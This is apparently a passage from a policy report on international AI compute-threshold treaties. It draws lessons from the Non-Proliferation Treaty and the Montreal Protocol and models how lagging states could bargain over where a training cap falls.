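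No middle-tier government voted on the Diffusion Rule. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Brazil's government can comment on the same terms as any company. A treaty's members would at least have agreed to it, but states that refused to join would face harsher treatment under Scher and colleagues' draft than the middle tier would have faced under the Diffusion Rule.

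A limit's purpose affects who falls under it. The American rules were meant to contain China and keep the United States ahead, so they sorted countries by alliance and risk of smuggling. A trusted operator could have done a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Dublin but would have needed special permission for the same run in Warsaw. If a treaty threshold were meant to prevent a dangerous model, there would be no reason to treat the two cities differently.

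One department in Washington could impose and lift all three restrictions. It dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months and the order on Anthropic after eighteen days, and the November rule took effect three days after BIS made it public. A treaty would give lagging states more warning and some say in any change, but it would be much harder to get rid of. Malaysia escaped its quota because a new administration dropped its predecessor's rule, which it disliked. To escape a limit under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Malaysia would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.

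## Two treaties that bound states unequally: nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The United States restricted other countries' access to chips and models without asking them. But governments have also accepted unequal rules by treaty, and two of those treaties have decades of results. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as having nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required rich countries to cut their use of harmful chemicals and gave poorer ones ten more years. Each treaty sorts countries with an exact line, as a compute threshold would, using a date in the first case and kilograms of the chemicals used per person in the second.

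### Five states and a date

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other member promises not to acquire such weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, after the cutoff had passed, so no other state could still qualify. India, which tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan, which did so in 1998, could join only by giving up their weapons. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991.

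The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is nearly impossible to change. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board, so any one of the five can block it. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement would give the United States and China similar power over its training cap.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text and presented identical drafts in Geneva in 1967. Other states could not change which countries the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons, but they won other terms. Article IV promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and disarmament, but sets no deadline. Italy and some other American allies objected to binding themselves permanently,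 so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which members would decide how long to extend it.

India helped to negotiate the treaty and then refused to sign. It argued that a fair treaty would stop existing arsenals from growing as well as prevent new ones, and that this one put nearly all the enforceable duties on countries without weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, called the result "nuclear apartheid". India also refused because it wanted to keep the option of matching China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later.

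### What the members without weapons received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main channel for the help that Article IV promises. In the early 2020s its fund aimed to raise about €90 million a year and served about 150 countries and territories, or roughly €600,000 each. The money pays for projects such as radiotherapy, crop breeding, insect control and training in reactor safety. These projects are useful, but the fund is too small to build even one nuclear power station, which costs billions. Contributions are voluntary, although the IAEA suggests a share for each country. Help depends on IAEA membership, so Pakistan receives it without having signed the treaty.

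Trade in nuclear equipment has caused more resentment. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales, and many developing members of the treaty complain that the group's rules undercut Article IV. In 2008, after India had reached an agreement with the United States, the group waived its main restriction for India. India thus kept its weapons and gained the civil nuclear trade that other states had renounced weapons to secure.

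Article VI sets no numerical target or deadline for measuring progress. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, mostly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals. None of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. Stauffacher, who would base an AI bargain on Article IV, concedes that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear bargain has delivered less than it promised.

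The treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and nine have them today. American alliances deserve part of the credit, since West Germany and South Korea had less need of a bomb under American protection. Supporters of a compute cap can cite this record as evidence that a limit can make the world safer, while critics can cite it as evidence that a limit can lock in the ranking of the states that accept it.

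### A permanent extension and a rival treaty

The treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995. Some developing countries, including Indonesia, wanted to extend it for fixed periods, which would have obliged the nuclear-weapon states to seek another extension each time. The United States and its allies campaigned for a permanent extension, and members adopted one without a vote. The states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the only date on which they could have let the treaty lapse. In return, members agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years, complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and work towards a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Governments finished negotiating the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

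The reviews work by consensus, so one government can block a final document. The May 2026 conference, like those of 2015 and 2022, ended deadlocked over a single regional issue, this time Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, told the newspaper Kommersant that the actions of Israel and the United States were to blame. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, finds governments still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain. The treaty remains in force without a final document, which suits states that are content with its current terms.

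In 2017 the states without nuclear weapons tried to write the rules themselves. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with Singapore abstaining. The treaty bans its members from having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has signed since, and a treaty binds only its members. Supporters hope that it will gradually make the weapons shameful to own, an effect that is hard to measure. A similar majority in the General Assembly could adopt a compute treaty with any threshold it chose, and the United States and China could ignore it.

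### How the ozone treaty got its 0.3 kilograms

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, insulating foam and aerosol cans, and for cleaning computer chips. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet light. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, do the same. The Montreal Protocol first covered five CFCs and three halons. A country calculates its consumption of each group in this way:

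consumption = production + imports − exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys

Under the Montreal Protocol, a kilogram of halon 1301 counts as much as about ten kilograms of CFC-11. The original terms required rich countries to return CFCs to their 1986 level, then cut them to 80% of that level and, by 1999, to half of it. Article 5 let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay all of these limits for ten years (Gallagher 1992, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*). Meanwhile, they could increase their consumption up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

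The line is the closest precedent for a threshold that takes account of lagging states, and its origin is only partly clear. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosted the talks, records that Canada, not a developing country, proposed the article in Geneva that April. The draft exempted any state that consumed less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person in 1986, for five or ten years, with governments yet to choose between the figures. Nigeria added a paragraph saying that parties should encourage aid for substitutes during the exemption. Argentina argued that controls on poor countries could not equal those on industrialised ones, which had caused more than 80% of the pollution.

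Experts from 33 countries attended, 11 of them from developing countries. India and China were not on the attendance list. The group on developing countries, under an Egyptian chair, met once, on the last day. Ghana noted how few experts from developing countries were taking part, and Colombia approved the report only with reservations because it had no Spanish translation of the working papers. Robert Reinstein, the American negotiator for this article, later said in a diplomatic oral history published by ADST that developing countries "basically were absent". The attendance list shows that some were present, though Ghana's complaint suggests that their participation was limited.

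UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, still gives a choice of 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per person. Its drafters noted that the substantive work on the article was unfinished and asked delegates to take it up early in the September meetings in Montreal. The treaty that governments adopted there on 16 September has 0.3, so they must have settled the figure in the preceding two months, probably in the last few days. Reinstein describes the per-person trigger but doesn't name anyone who proposed 0.3, so who proposed it remains unknown.

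The effect of the change is easier to establish. UNEP put world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 at about 1.14 million tonnes. Gallagher reports that developing countries had over 75% of the world's people and accounted for less than 16% of consumption. With about five billion people in the world, that works out as:

(0.16 × 1.14 billion kg) / (0.75 × 5 billion people) ≈ 0.05 kg per person

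A limit of 0.1 would have let an average developing country double its consumption, and 0.2 would have let it quadruple. The adopted limit of 0.3 allowed a sixfold increase. Developing countries also got the longer of the two delays, and Nigeria's request for aid became a pledge by all parties to help arrange it. These gains could reflect developing countries' influence in Montreal, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Rich countries may have conceded the higher limit because they gave up little by doing so at the time.

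The final text, unlike the earlier drafts, also required a state to be a developing country. In 1989 the members decided that this category covered all of the Group of 77, then 126 states, plus China, Albania, Mongolia and Namibia. By 1991 Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all in this category, had reported consumption above the threshold and temporarily lost the extra time.

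### India and China refuse the first terms

By the end of 1988, 29 countries and the European Economic Community had ratified the protocol, and UNEP estimated that they accounted for 83% of world consumption. India and China had stayed out. Their use was modest, but other countries worried that it would grow. At 0.3 kilograms per person, their roughly 1.9 billion people would have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, more than the 480,000 or so that halving rich countries' consumption would have saved. According to a study that Gallagher cites, one more standard aerosol can per person per year in China would have emitted as much as the United States was cutting.

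The two governments objected to the cost and to the terms on which they would get replacements. At a conference in London in March 1989, the Chinese delegation called the protocol unfair. A study for the British government's aid agency estimated India's extra costs at $1 billion over twenty years and projected that Indian consumption would grow four and a half times by 2010 without controls. India also wanted the right to make the substitutes itself. Western companies owned the patents on some of them, and a country that gave up its own CFC factories might have had to buy them from those companies at whatever price they set. Dependency theorists had described the same arrangement in Latin American industry.

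The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them and, later, to restrict products containing those chemicals. Reinstein says this was meant to warn countries such as South Korea that they would gain nothing commercially from refusing to join. Otherwise, a Korean refrigerator made with cheap CFCs would have undercut an American one made with costly substitutes. A state that didn't join but took equivalent measures could keep trading. According to Reinstein, "we never had to impose restrictions" because everyone eventually joined.

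Threats alone did not bring in India and China, so the members met in London in June 1990 to change the terms. The United States at first opposed any fund, worrying less about the sums than about the precedent for costlier problems such as climate change. Donors wanted the World Bank to run the money, while many developing countries wanted UNEP. They compromised on a Multilateral Fund overseen by a committee of 14 governments, half of them from developing countries. The World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme would carry out the work. Rich countries would contribute on a scale based on their UN dues, on top of their other aid.

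The first budget was $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991, which released another $40 million. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, gives the new total as $200 million. India joined in 1992. No AI offer so far has a budget that rises when a particular country joins.

The London meeting also tied developing countries' obligations to the delivery of money and technology. India had held up the talks over technology, and the compromise lets a developing country notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived. India interpreted this broadly to mean that without the technology it "did not have to stop making CFCs". As part of the same package, rich countries agreed to cut CFCs by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and to end them completely by 2000 (Hansard, 1990).

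The London meeting also changed who could adjust the controls. Under the original treaty, a two-thirds majority could tighten them for everyone if it accounted for at least half of members' consumption, so the biggest users had the deciding weight. The new rule requires a majority among the developing countries and a majority among the others, which gave the poorer countries a joint veto over later cuts. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have never had such a veto over anything that matters to the five nuclear-weapon states.

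### What the fund paid for

The money came slowly. Before the London meeting, UNEP had estimated total costs of $2 billion to $10 billion over 10 to 18 years. Even the lowest estimate, spread over the longest period, came to $111 million a year, but the first budget averaged $53 million a year. By the members' meeting in Copenhagen in 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands had fallen behind on their payments, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. *The phase continues* (1995), in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India had hoped for about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million. It also complained that industrialised countries had moved to stop India exporting refrigerant gases.

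The fund kept growing despite all this. UNEP reported in the mid-1990s that after four years the fund had collected nearly $340 million and begun work in more than 70 developing countries. Its members agreed on about $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund pays only "agreed incremental costs", the difference between what a project costs with the treaty and what it would have cost without it. When a factory switched to a new refrigerant, the fund paid only for the conversion.

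Developing countries began their freeze on CFCs in 1999, after a grace period that governments had granted to give them time to find money and alternative technology (edie, *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*). By 2010 they had ended nearly all use. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator in Montreal, told the US Senate that the treaty had grown from eight controlled chemicals to over 90, and that new technology had made most of these chemicals obsolete. The two ozone treaties prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. In the 2010s, however, factories in eastern China made CFC-11 illegally, and scientists detected it by measuring the air.

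Aid created its own dependency problem. Many early projects converted factories to HCFCs, substitutes that still damage ozone, though less. Gallagher warned that subsidies could trap poor countries in a technology that rich ones would soon abandon. Something like this happened when the members later agreed to phase out HCFCs too, and developing countries had to convert again, with more help from the fund. Any AI aid programme that installs one generation of chips or one company's models runs a similar risk.

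### The two records side by side

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The line | A nuclear test before 1 January 1967 | A developing country using under 0.3 kg per person a year |
| Who had easier terms | Five states that already had the weapons | States that had used little |
| For how long | No end date | Ten years |
| Promised in return | Peaceful technology and talks on disarmament | Help with substitutes and, from 1990, the extra costs |
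| Paid | About €90 million a year sought in the early 2020s, all voluntary | $160–240 million for the first three years, about $965 million for 2024–26, by assessed shares |
| Large holdouts | India stayed out and got civil nuclear trade in 2008 | India and China joined after the terms changed |
| Who can change the limits | A majority that includes all five | Majorities in both groups |
| The gap today | Five states keep their status | Nearly all states have given up CFCs |

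The ozone treaty set the same end point for every country, to be reached at different speeds. The nuclear treaty sets different end points for different members, and Article VI, which was supposed to bring those end points together, has no timetable. The ozone treaty also has its own Multilateral Fund, and a developing country that misses a target can plead a shortage of funds. The IAEA's programme is separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would continue unchanged for a country that left the treaty but stayed in the agency.

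The technologies probably explain the treaties' different outcomes as much as the drafting does. People wanted CFCs only for uses such as refrigeration, so giving them up was no sacrifice once a safe substitute cost about the same. A nuclear weapon has no substitute, and it gives its owner power partly because others lack one. Even with generous funding to convert their arsenals, the five nuclear-weapon states would most likely have kept them.

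### How well either treaty fits AI

Writers on AI often draw on the nuclear example, as Stauffacher does. The 2025 proposal for a US-led frontier project has "an NPT for AI" in its title. Others reject the comparison, including Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, who argued in 2023 that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI.

One good reason to doubt the nuclear comparison is that the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same, while the compute needed for a given AI ability may fall about threefold a year. For safeguards purposes, the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. If compute needs do fall that fast, an inspector who looked for the same amount of compute for a decade would miss models that had reached the same ability with less. Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear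 technology, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3–5% and a bomb generally needs about 90%. The same AI model can help both a doctor and a hacker. Even with the clearer nuclear distinction, states have long disputed what Iran may do under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The nuclear comparison fits AI best in how the line is drawn. Whatever its FLOP threshold, a cap that lets companies keep models they trained before it took effect works like the nuclear treaty's cut-off of 1 January 1967, because what a company did before the date decides what it may have afterwards. Stauffacher offers a way to avoid this, a limit based on what a system can do, which would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. The nuclear treaty could have done the same only by requiring the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

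The ozone treaty's per-person line would work badly for compute, although it looks more attractive to a lagging state than the nuclear treaty's line. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about two for every thousand people. China had about 2 million for 1.4 billion people, or about 1.4 per thousand. A line at the world average per person would therefore exempt China, whose companies train some of the most capable models, while Iceland would cross it with about 800 chips. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which were over the ozone line in 1991, could easily be over this one too. Counting per person made sense for CFCs because every kilogram did the same damage, wherever it came from, and the total was what mattered. The danger from a very large training run doesn't depend on how many people live in the country that hosts it.

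A ten-year delay causes a related problem. Take the 500-chip state again, whose largest run is now about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If that doubles each year, after ten years it will be:

1.4 × 10^24 × 2^10 ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, this state could exceed the limit by a factor of 14 just before the limit began to apply to it. For CFCs, the negotiators could calculate the worst case by multiplying 0.3 kilograms by the population, then decide whether to accept it. Those who support a cap because one model might cause a catastrophe can't put a comparable upper bound on the harm. A delay would be much easier to defend for registering chips or paying inspectors, because poor countries could put these off without letting anyone train a dangerous model.

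Companies developing alternatives to CFCs had a reason to accept a ban because it created a market for their new products. Open-weight models below a compute cap could likewise substitute for more powerful ones in a health ministry, but not in armed forces that need to be ahead of their rivals. The ozone comparison therefore fits civilian uses better and the nuclear one fits military uses better, but a single compute threshold would cover both.

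The fund's rule on incremental costs would also be awkward for a training cap, because a country that would never have trained a frontier model would give up almost no training and so would receive almost nothing. Malawi could claim for an inspector's salary, while India could claim for a large cluster that it could no longer use as planned. Lagging states that want money to help schools and clinics use AI would have to ask for it on other grounds, such as a share of the benefits that the leaders' older models keep producing.

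The ozone treaty has disappointed people as a template before. *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick, 1999) describes how its success raised hopes for cooperation on other environmental threats, and how diplomats then searched it for lessons for climate change. The climate talks went much less well. Reinstein, who led the American side in both the ozone and climate talks, points out that the ozone negotiators had chemical companies in the room to say which cuts were feasible. AI companies would probably be even more useful to negotiators, since they hold most of the data on large training runs, but they also have more to gain from a threshold that suits them.

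India and China got better terms in the ozone treaty because their growth could have cancelled the cuts everyone else was making. China is already at the AI frontier, so in talks on a compute threshold it would be one of the states the threshold binds. Only a few lagging states have growth that might matter in the same way, and India and the Gulf states are near the top of that list because of the clusters they plan. Smaller countries had little bargaining power in London but still gained from the agreement. The extra $80 million in the fund's first budget was meant to bring in India and China, but the fund worked in more than 70 countries.

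## Whether lagging states can influence where a threshold falls

India and China won better terms in the ozone treaty because their growth could have undone everyone else's cuts. The same reasoning applies to compute thresholds. A government has leverage when the other members of an agreement would lose something by excluding it, and it can extract at most what they would lose.

### What a signature is worth

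In bargaining theory, a side's outside option is whatever it has if the talks fail. Each side also has a participation condition: a lagging state joins only if membership, including any payment, leaves it at least as well off as staying out, and the leaders pay it to join only if they would lose more from its absence than from the payment.

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the limit on a lagging state's influence. Suppose an agreement is worth B to the leading states, and one violation anywhere would destroy that value. If a lagging state stays out, it would host a forbidden training run with probability s. The leaders would then lose s × B on average, so they would make concessions worth up to that amount to get its signature. If B is 100 and s is 2%, the signature is worth 2.

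Ten such states acting together could ask for about 20. The exact figure is slightly lower, because the agreement can collapse only once:

100 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 18

Ten separate bargains could in principle bring in as much. But leaders might ignore a risk of 2% and still worry about one of 18%. Suppose they would abandon the agreement if the chance of a violation rose above 10%. The chance is 9.6% with five of these states outside and 11.4% with six. Six states acting together could therefore threaten the whole 100, although each alone threatens only 2.

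A treaty's rules for taking effect can give a single state bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty, could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia ratified the protocol that November. Lagging states could ask for a similar clause in a compute treaty, requiring ratification by states that host a set share of the chips suited to training.

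### Why a low threshold needs more signatures

The probability s depends mostly on where the threshold falls. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 37,000 H100-class chips at one site. Hardly any lagging state could host that, so for most of them s is practically zero and the leaders gain almost nothing from their signatures. The exceptions are states with very large projects under way, such as India and the Gulf monarchies.

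A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 370 chips, and one of 10^22 takes four. Dozens of states could host the first, and almost any state with a good university cluster could host the second. Suppose 60 states each had a 0.5% chance of breaking a low limit. Their combined risk would be about 26%, but each signature would remove only one state's 0.5% chance. Lowering the threshold therefore spreads leverage from a few states to many, which can use it only if they act together. A low threshold requires either the consent of the states it binds or a way to force them to comply.

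That result assumes that a small violation would do great damage. A single run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would produce a model no more alarming than those people can already download. If leaders thought such a run would destroy a tenth of the agreement's value, all the figures above would shrink tenfold. Scher and colleagues would put the stakes far higher, since they compare a non-signatory's creation of superintelligence with a mass thermonuclear exchange. Leaders who agreed would offer more for signatures, but would also be willing to use more force.

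Distributed training could raise s for groups of states. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe this method, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. Eight states with 5,000 chips each would have 40,000 between them, enough in theory for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, although slow links between data centres would reduce that amount of compute. Nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest training runs.

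Economists who study environmental treaties find that needing everyone's consent is a serious handicap. No third party can enforce such a treaty, so staying in it has to be in each member's interest. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, finds that such treaties achieve little when many countries are involved. *A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that the workable number of members varies with the problem. Three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others, but cooperation among that many countries lasts only when the gains from it are small. For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters.

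The leaders can do something similar with compute by choosing a high threshold, which requires few signatures. Lagging states may therefore influence the number by asking for a lot in return for joining. If 60 governments demanded money, votes and exemptions before they accepted 10^24 FLOP, Washington and Beijing would have another reason to settle on 10^26. The higher threshold would suit a government that fears inspectors, but a government that wanted the lower one for safety would have helped to defeat it by bargaining.

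### When refusing costs more than joining

The leaders can also reduce what they have to pay by making it worse for a state to stay out. Suppose in the model that joining costs the state 1, because it must register chips and give up some plans, and that its signature is worth 2 to the leaders. The two sides can then agree on any payment between 1 and 2.

Suppose the leaders now threaten to stop selling chips to non-members. The embargo would cost them 0.3 and cut the chance of a violation from 2% to 0.5%. Refusing to pay the state to join would then leave them with a total loss of 0.8, so they would no longer offer more than that. If the embargo would cost the state 3, it is better off joining without payment and losing 1. It would sign voluntarily but end up worse off than if nobody had proposed the agreement.

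*Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2009) argues that when some governments can remove the existing situation from everyone else's options, their preferences count for more in the design of institutions. According to a description of Gruber's book *Ruling the World* on the bookseller Powell's website, such governments have "go-it-alone power" because they would still benefit if the losers opted out. A voluntary signature is therefore weak evidence that an agreement made the signatory better off.

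The main incentive under discussion is access to advanced chips, which an embargo would withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes four institutions, with chip access as a key incentive for joining each. Permission to buy chips at the market price costs the seller nothing, and it is worth little to a government that can't afford them.

An embargo does not affect chips already in a country, which would keep working for years, so a state that owns some has the most leverage at the start, before its hardware ages.

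Weaker states can also make concessions to stronger ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rivals in unequal positions deciding whether to enter an AI treaty. Even a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might gain by joining, if the race is dangerous enough. If the leader still refuses, the laggard could offer it concessions. This model fits China and the United States better than Malawi and the United States. Still, a poor state that fears a catastrophe more than the leaders do might accept a limit without asking for anything in return.

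### Votes in the General Assembly

Lagging states' main resource is their votes. A two-thirds majority in the General Assembly takes at most 129 votes, and the G77 has more voting members than that. But the Assembly couldn't bind the United States or China to a treaty they refused to sign.

Cai and Guan (2026) write in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that developing countries are heard most in forums with high legitimacy and little binding power. They have the least influence where the rules are most binding, such as in technical standards bodies, export-control arrangements and bilateral technology deals. So far their votes have helped shape the UN's Scientific Panel but have not changed any compute threshold.

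Even a consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision, may give weaker states little influence. Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power*, studied how consensus worked at the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT. Governments opened trade rounds by bargaining under the formal rules but closed them by bargaining from power, and the results favoured the strong. The United States and the European Community also dominated the agenda. At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, both planned to leave the old GATT for the new WTO. Any country could formally reject the new package, which included rules on drug patents, but it would then have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

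Guarding against this would require a rule that the leaders could not escape by founding a new body, and no such rule exists for AI. The legal scholar Guzman points out that a state can avoid a new international rule by withholding its consent, and that this gives individual states the greatest possible protection. Withholding consent protects a state from legal duties, but other states could still impose a chip embargo on it.

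The next procedural contest is the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, which officials appointed by the President of the General Assembly will run. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the review's scope may matter more than any vote. A narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, while a broad one could let every state assess arrangements made elsewhere, possibly including a compute threshold.

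### Legitimacy

Powerful states usually want weaker ones inside an organisation because rules with wide support work better. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, argues that they win this support by writing legal safeguards into the founding treaty. The ozone treaty's double majority fits that pattern, though India's and China's growing use of CFCs was also an important reason for it.

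On compute, the legitimacy that lagging states can lend an agreement has won them wording, such as the non-binding promise of trusted evaluators in every region in September's Call for Control. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their draft on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to invite the world to share in AI's safe benefits. Their Executive Council could let other members of its choosing join its debates without a vote. In their commentary, they leave the council's final membership to negotiation and expect the outcome to depend on each state's bargaining advantages. A state with only legitimacy to offer would probably be invited to speak but not to vote.

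### Critical minerals

According to Jahangir and Hendrix, DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals at the UN in September 2026. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also raised minerals there. He tied Africa's part in writing AI rules to its mineral resources and wanted more of the ore processed on the continent. Neither asked for a particular limit on training.

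DR Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt and has shown that it will use this position. In 2025 it halted exports and later replaced the ban with quotas, which pushed up the price. That December it signed a strategic partnership covering minerals with the United States, on the same day as a US-brokered peace accord with Rwanda. Its minerals evidently helped it win American attention and investment.

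Mineral embargoes would be a blunt tool against AI companies. Chips contain very little cobalt, and most of the metal goes into batteries, so an embargo would hurt carmakers long before it stopped AI training. Chinese companies also own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the cobalt. South Africa has a similar position in platinum, which is more important for catalytic converters than for data centres.

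China has used minerals more effectively. In a November 2025 truce, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that rare earths were still on the agenda when the two presidents met in September 2026. A country can therefore use minerals to change an American technology rule, at least if it controls the refining as well as the mines. Most African producers export their ore or metal for others to refine.

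### Electricity, sites and markets

A state with cheap electricity, money and land can offer AI companies a place to build. The Gulf monarchies did so in 2025, and Washington announced chip deals with them. This is the clearest case of lagging states improving their access to chips through bargaining. Cai and Guan list capital, energy and infrastructure among the assets developing countries could turn into influence.

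Sites also raise s. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case where a state outside an agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest builders so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, which would let them stay ahead of the newcomer. An energy-rich state could therefore put the agreement at risk by threatening to build, and Finke expects members to press such states to join. The threat is weaker if an American company owns the chips, because the company or its government could stop the run.

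Many countries have spare electricity. If Kenya asks too much for a site, a company can go to Norway or Paraguay, and this competition lowers the price any of them can charge.

Market size is the only source of leverage that has produced an actual threshold. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP without needing anyone else's permission, and it applies to foreign developers who sell there. Most EU members have no frontier developer, although France has Mistral. India or Brazil could pass a similar law, and smaller states could try one through a regional market. Such a law can require reports or tests before a sale, but it can't cap training in another country, and companies may stay away from a small market.

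Joint buying is more realistic for small states. Cai and Guan recommend that states in a region buy cloud services and models together. They also recommend contract clauses that prevent lock-in, such as the right to move data and terms for replacing a supplier. These clauses would reduce dependency without changing the threshold.

### Rival suppliers and forums

A government has a stronger bargaining position if it can turn to another supplier or another club. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States leads Pax Silica, which coordinates raw materials and other supplies for computing. Cai and Guan expect developing countries to practise "forum shopping" by raising computing power at the G20, ethics at UNESCO and technology at BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

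Schoemaker is less hopeful because each club chooses its own members. A state with nothing to trade has to accept the terms on offer, which amounts to "dependency with better access". Schoemaker considers it significant that the states with the least leverage defend the UN most firmly. The big powers have less need to commit to one forum. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a China-based organisation and its partners, proposes a UN-centred framework in which all countries participate equally. China publicly supports that idea while negotiating privately with Washington.

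Competition between the United States and China has produced offers of training, chips and finance, though little of what was offered has arrived. It has not affected any threshold, and a joint cap could end the competition. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, neither power would normally sell chips to outsiders, so a state that had been playing one supplier off against the other would have to deal with both together. This may be the largest bargaining loss that a lagging state would suffer from an American-Chinese agreement, and it could happen even if the threshold were far above anything the state could train.

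### Can the bloc hold together?

States in the model gain by acting together, but the model assumes ten equal members. Suppose instead that one of the ten has a 10% chance of hosting a violation and the other nine have 0.2% each. The leaders could offer the first state up to 10 on its own, and the remaining nine would then be worth about 1.8 together. The first state therefore has good reason to settle early, and the leaders have good reason to approach it first.

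Cai and Guan's classification suggests that real blocs would split in much the same way. They place India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in a group that wants to shape its own technology and rules. Most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian states balance between outside sets of rules, and Pacific and Caribbean states rely heavily on international organisations. Cai and Guan note a tension between the strongest group's ambitions and its claim to speak for the South.

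One analysis forecasts that the Global South will not become a third pole in AI governance in the near term, because its members differ too much in ability, in whom they depend on, and in the rules they prefer. Instead, it forecasts looser coordination on particular issues, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages. The analysis covers about 22 of more than 150 economies, comes from a Chinese university and was presented at a conference in Shanghai. But speeches at the UN in September are consistent with its forecast, since Argentina opposed almost any regulation and Türkiye wanted a treaty.

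Compute thresholds are not on Cai and Guan's list of likely issues. If they are right, the bloc will bargain over access and leave the number to others. An access demand can still constrain the number. The report recommends at least one shared computing centre in each region, with no fewer than 10,000 high-end GPUs. If these were H100-class chips, a centre could perform:

10,000 × 2.7 × 10^21 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days

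That is 27 times a 10^24 FLOP cap and about a quarter of a 10^26 cap. Under the low cap, the centre could run finished models and train small ones, but could not use all its chips to train a single model for three months. Governments that want such centres for training therefore have reason to prefer a higher threshold, even if they have not said so.

### If Washington and Beijing set the number alone

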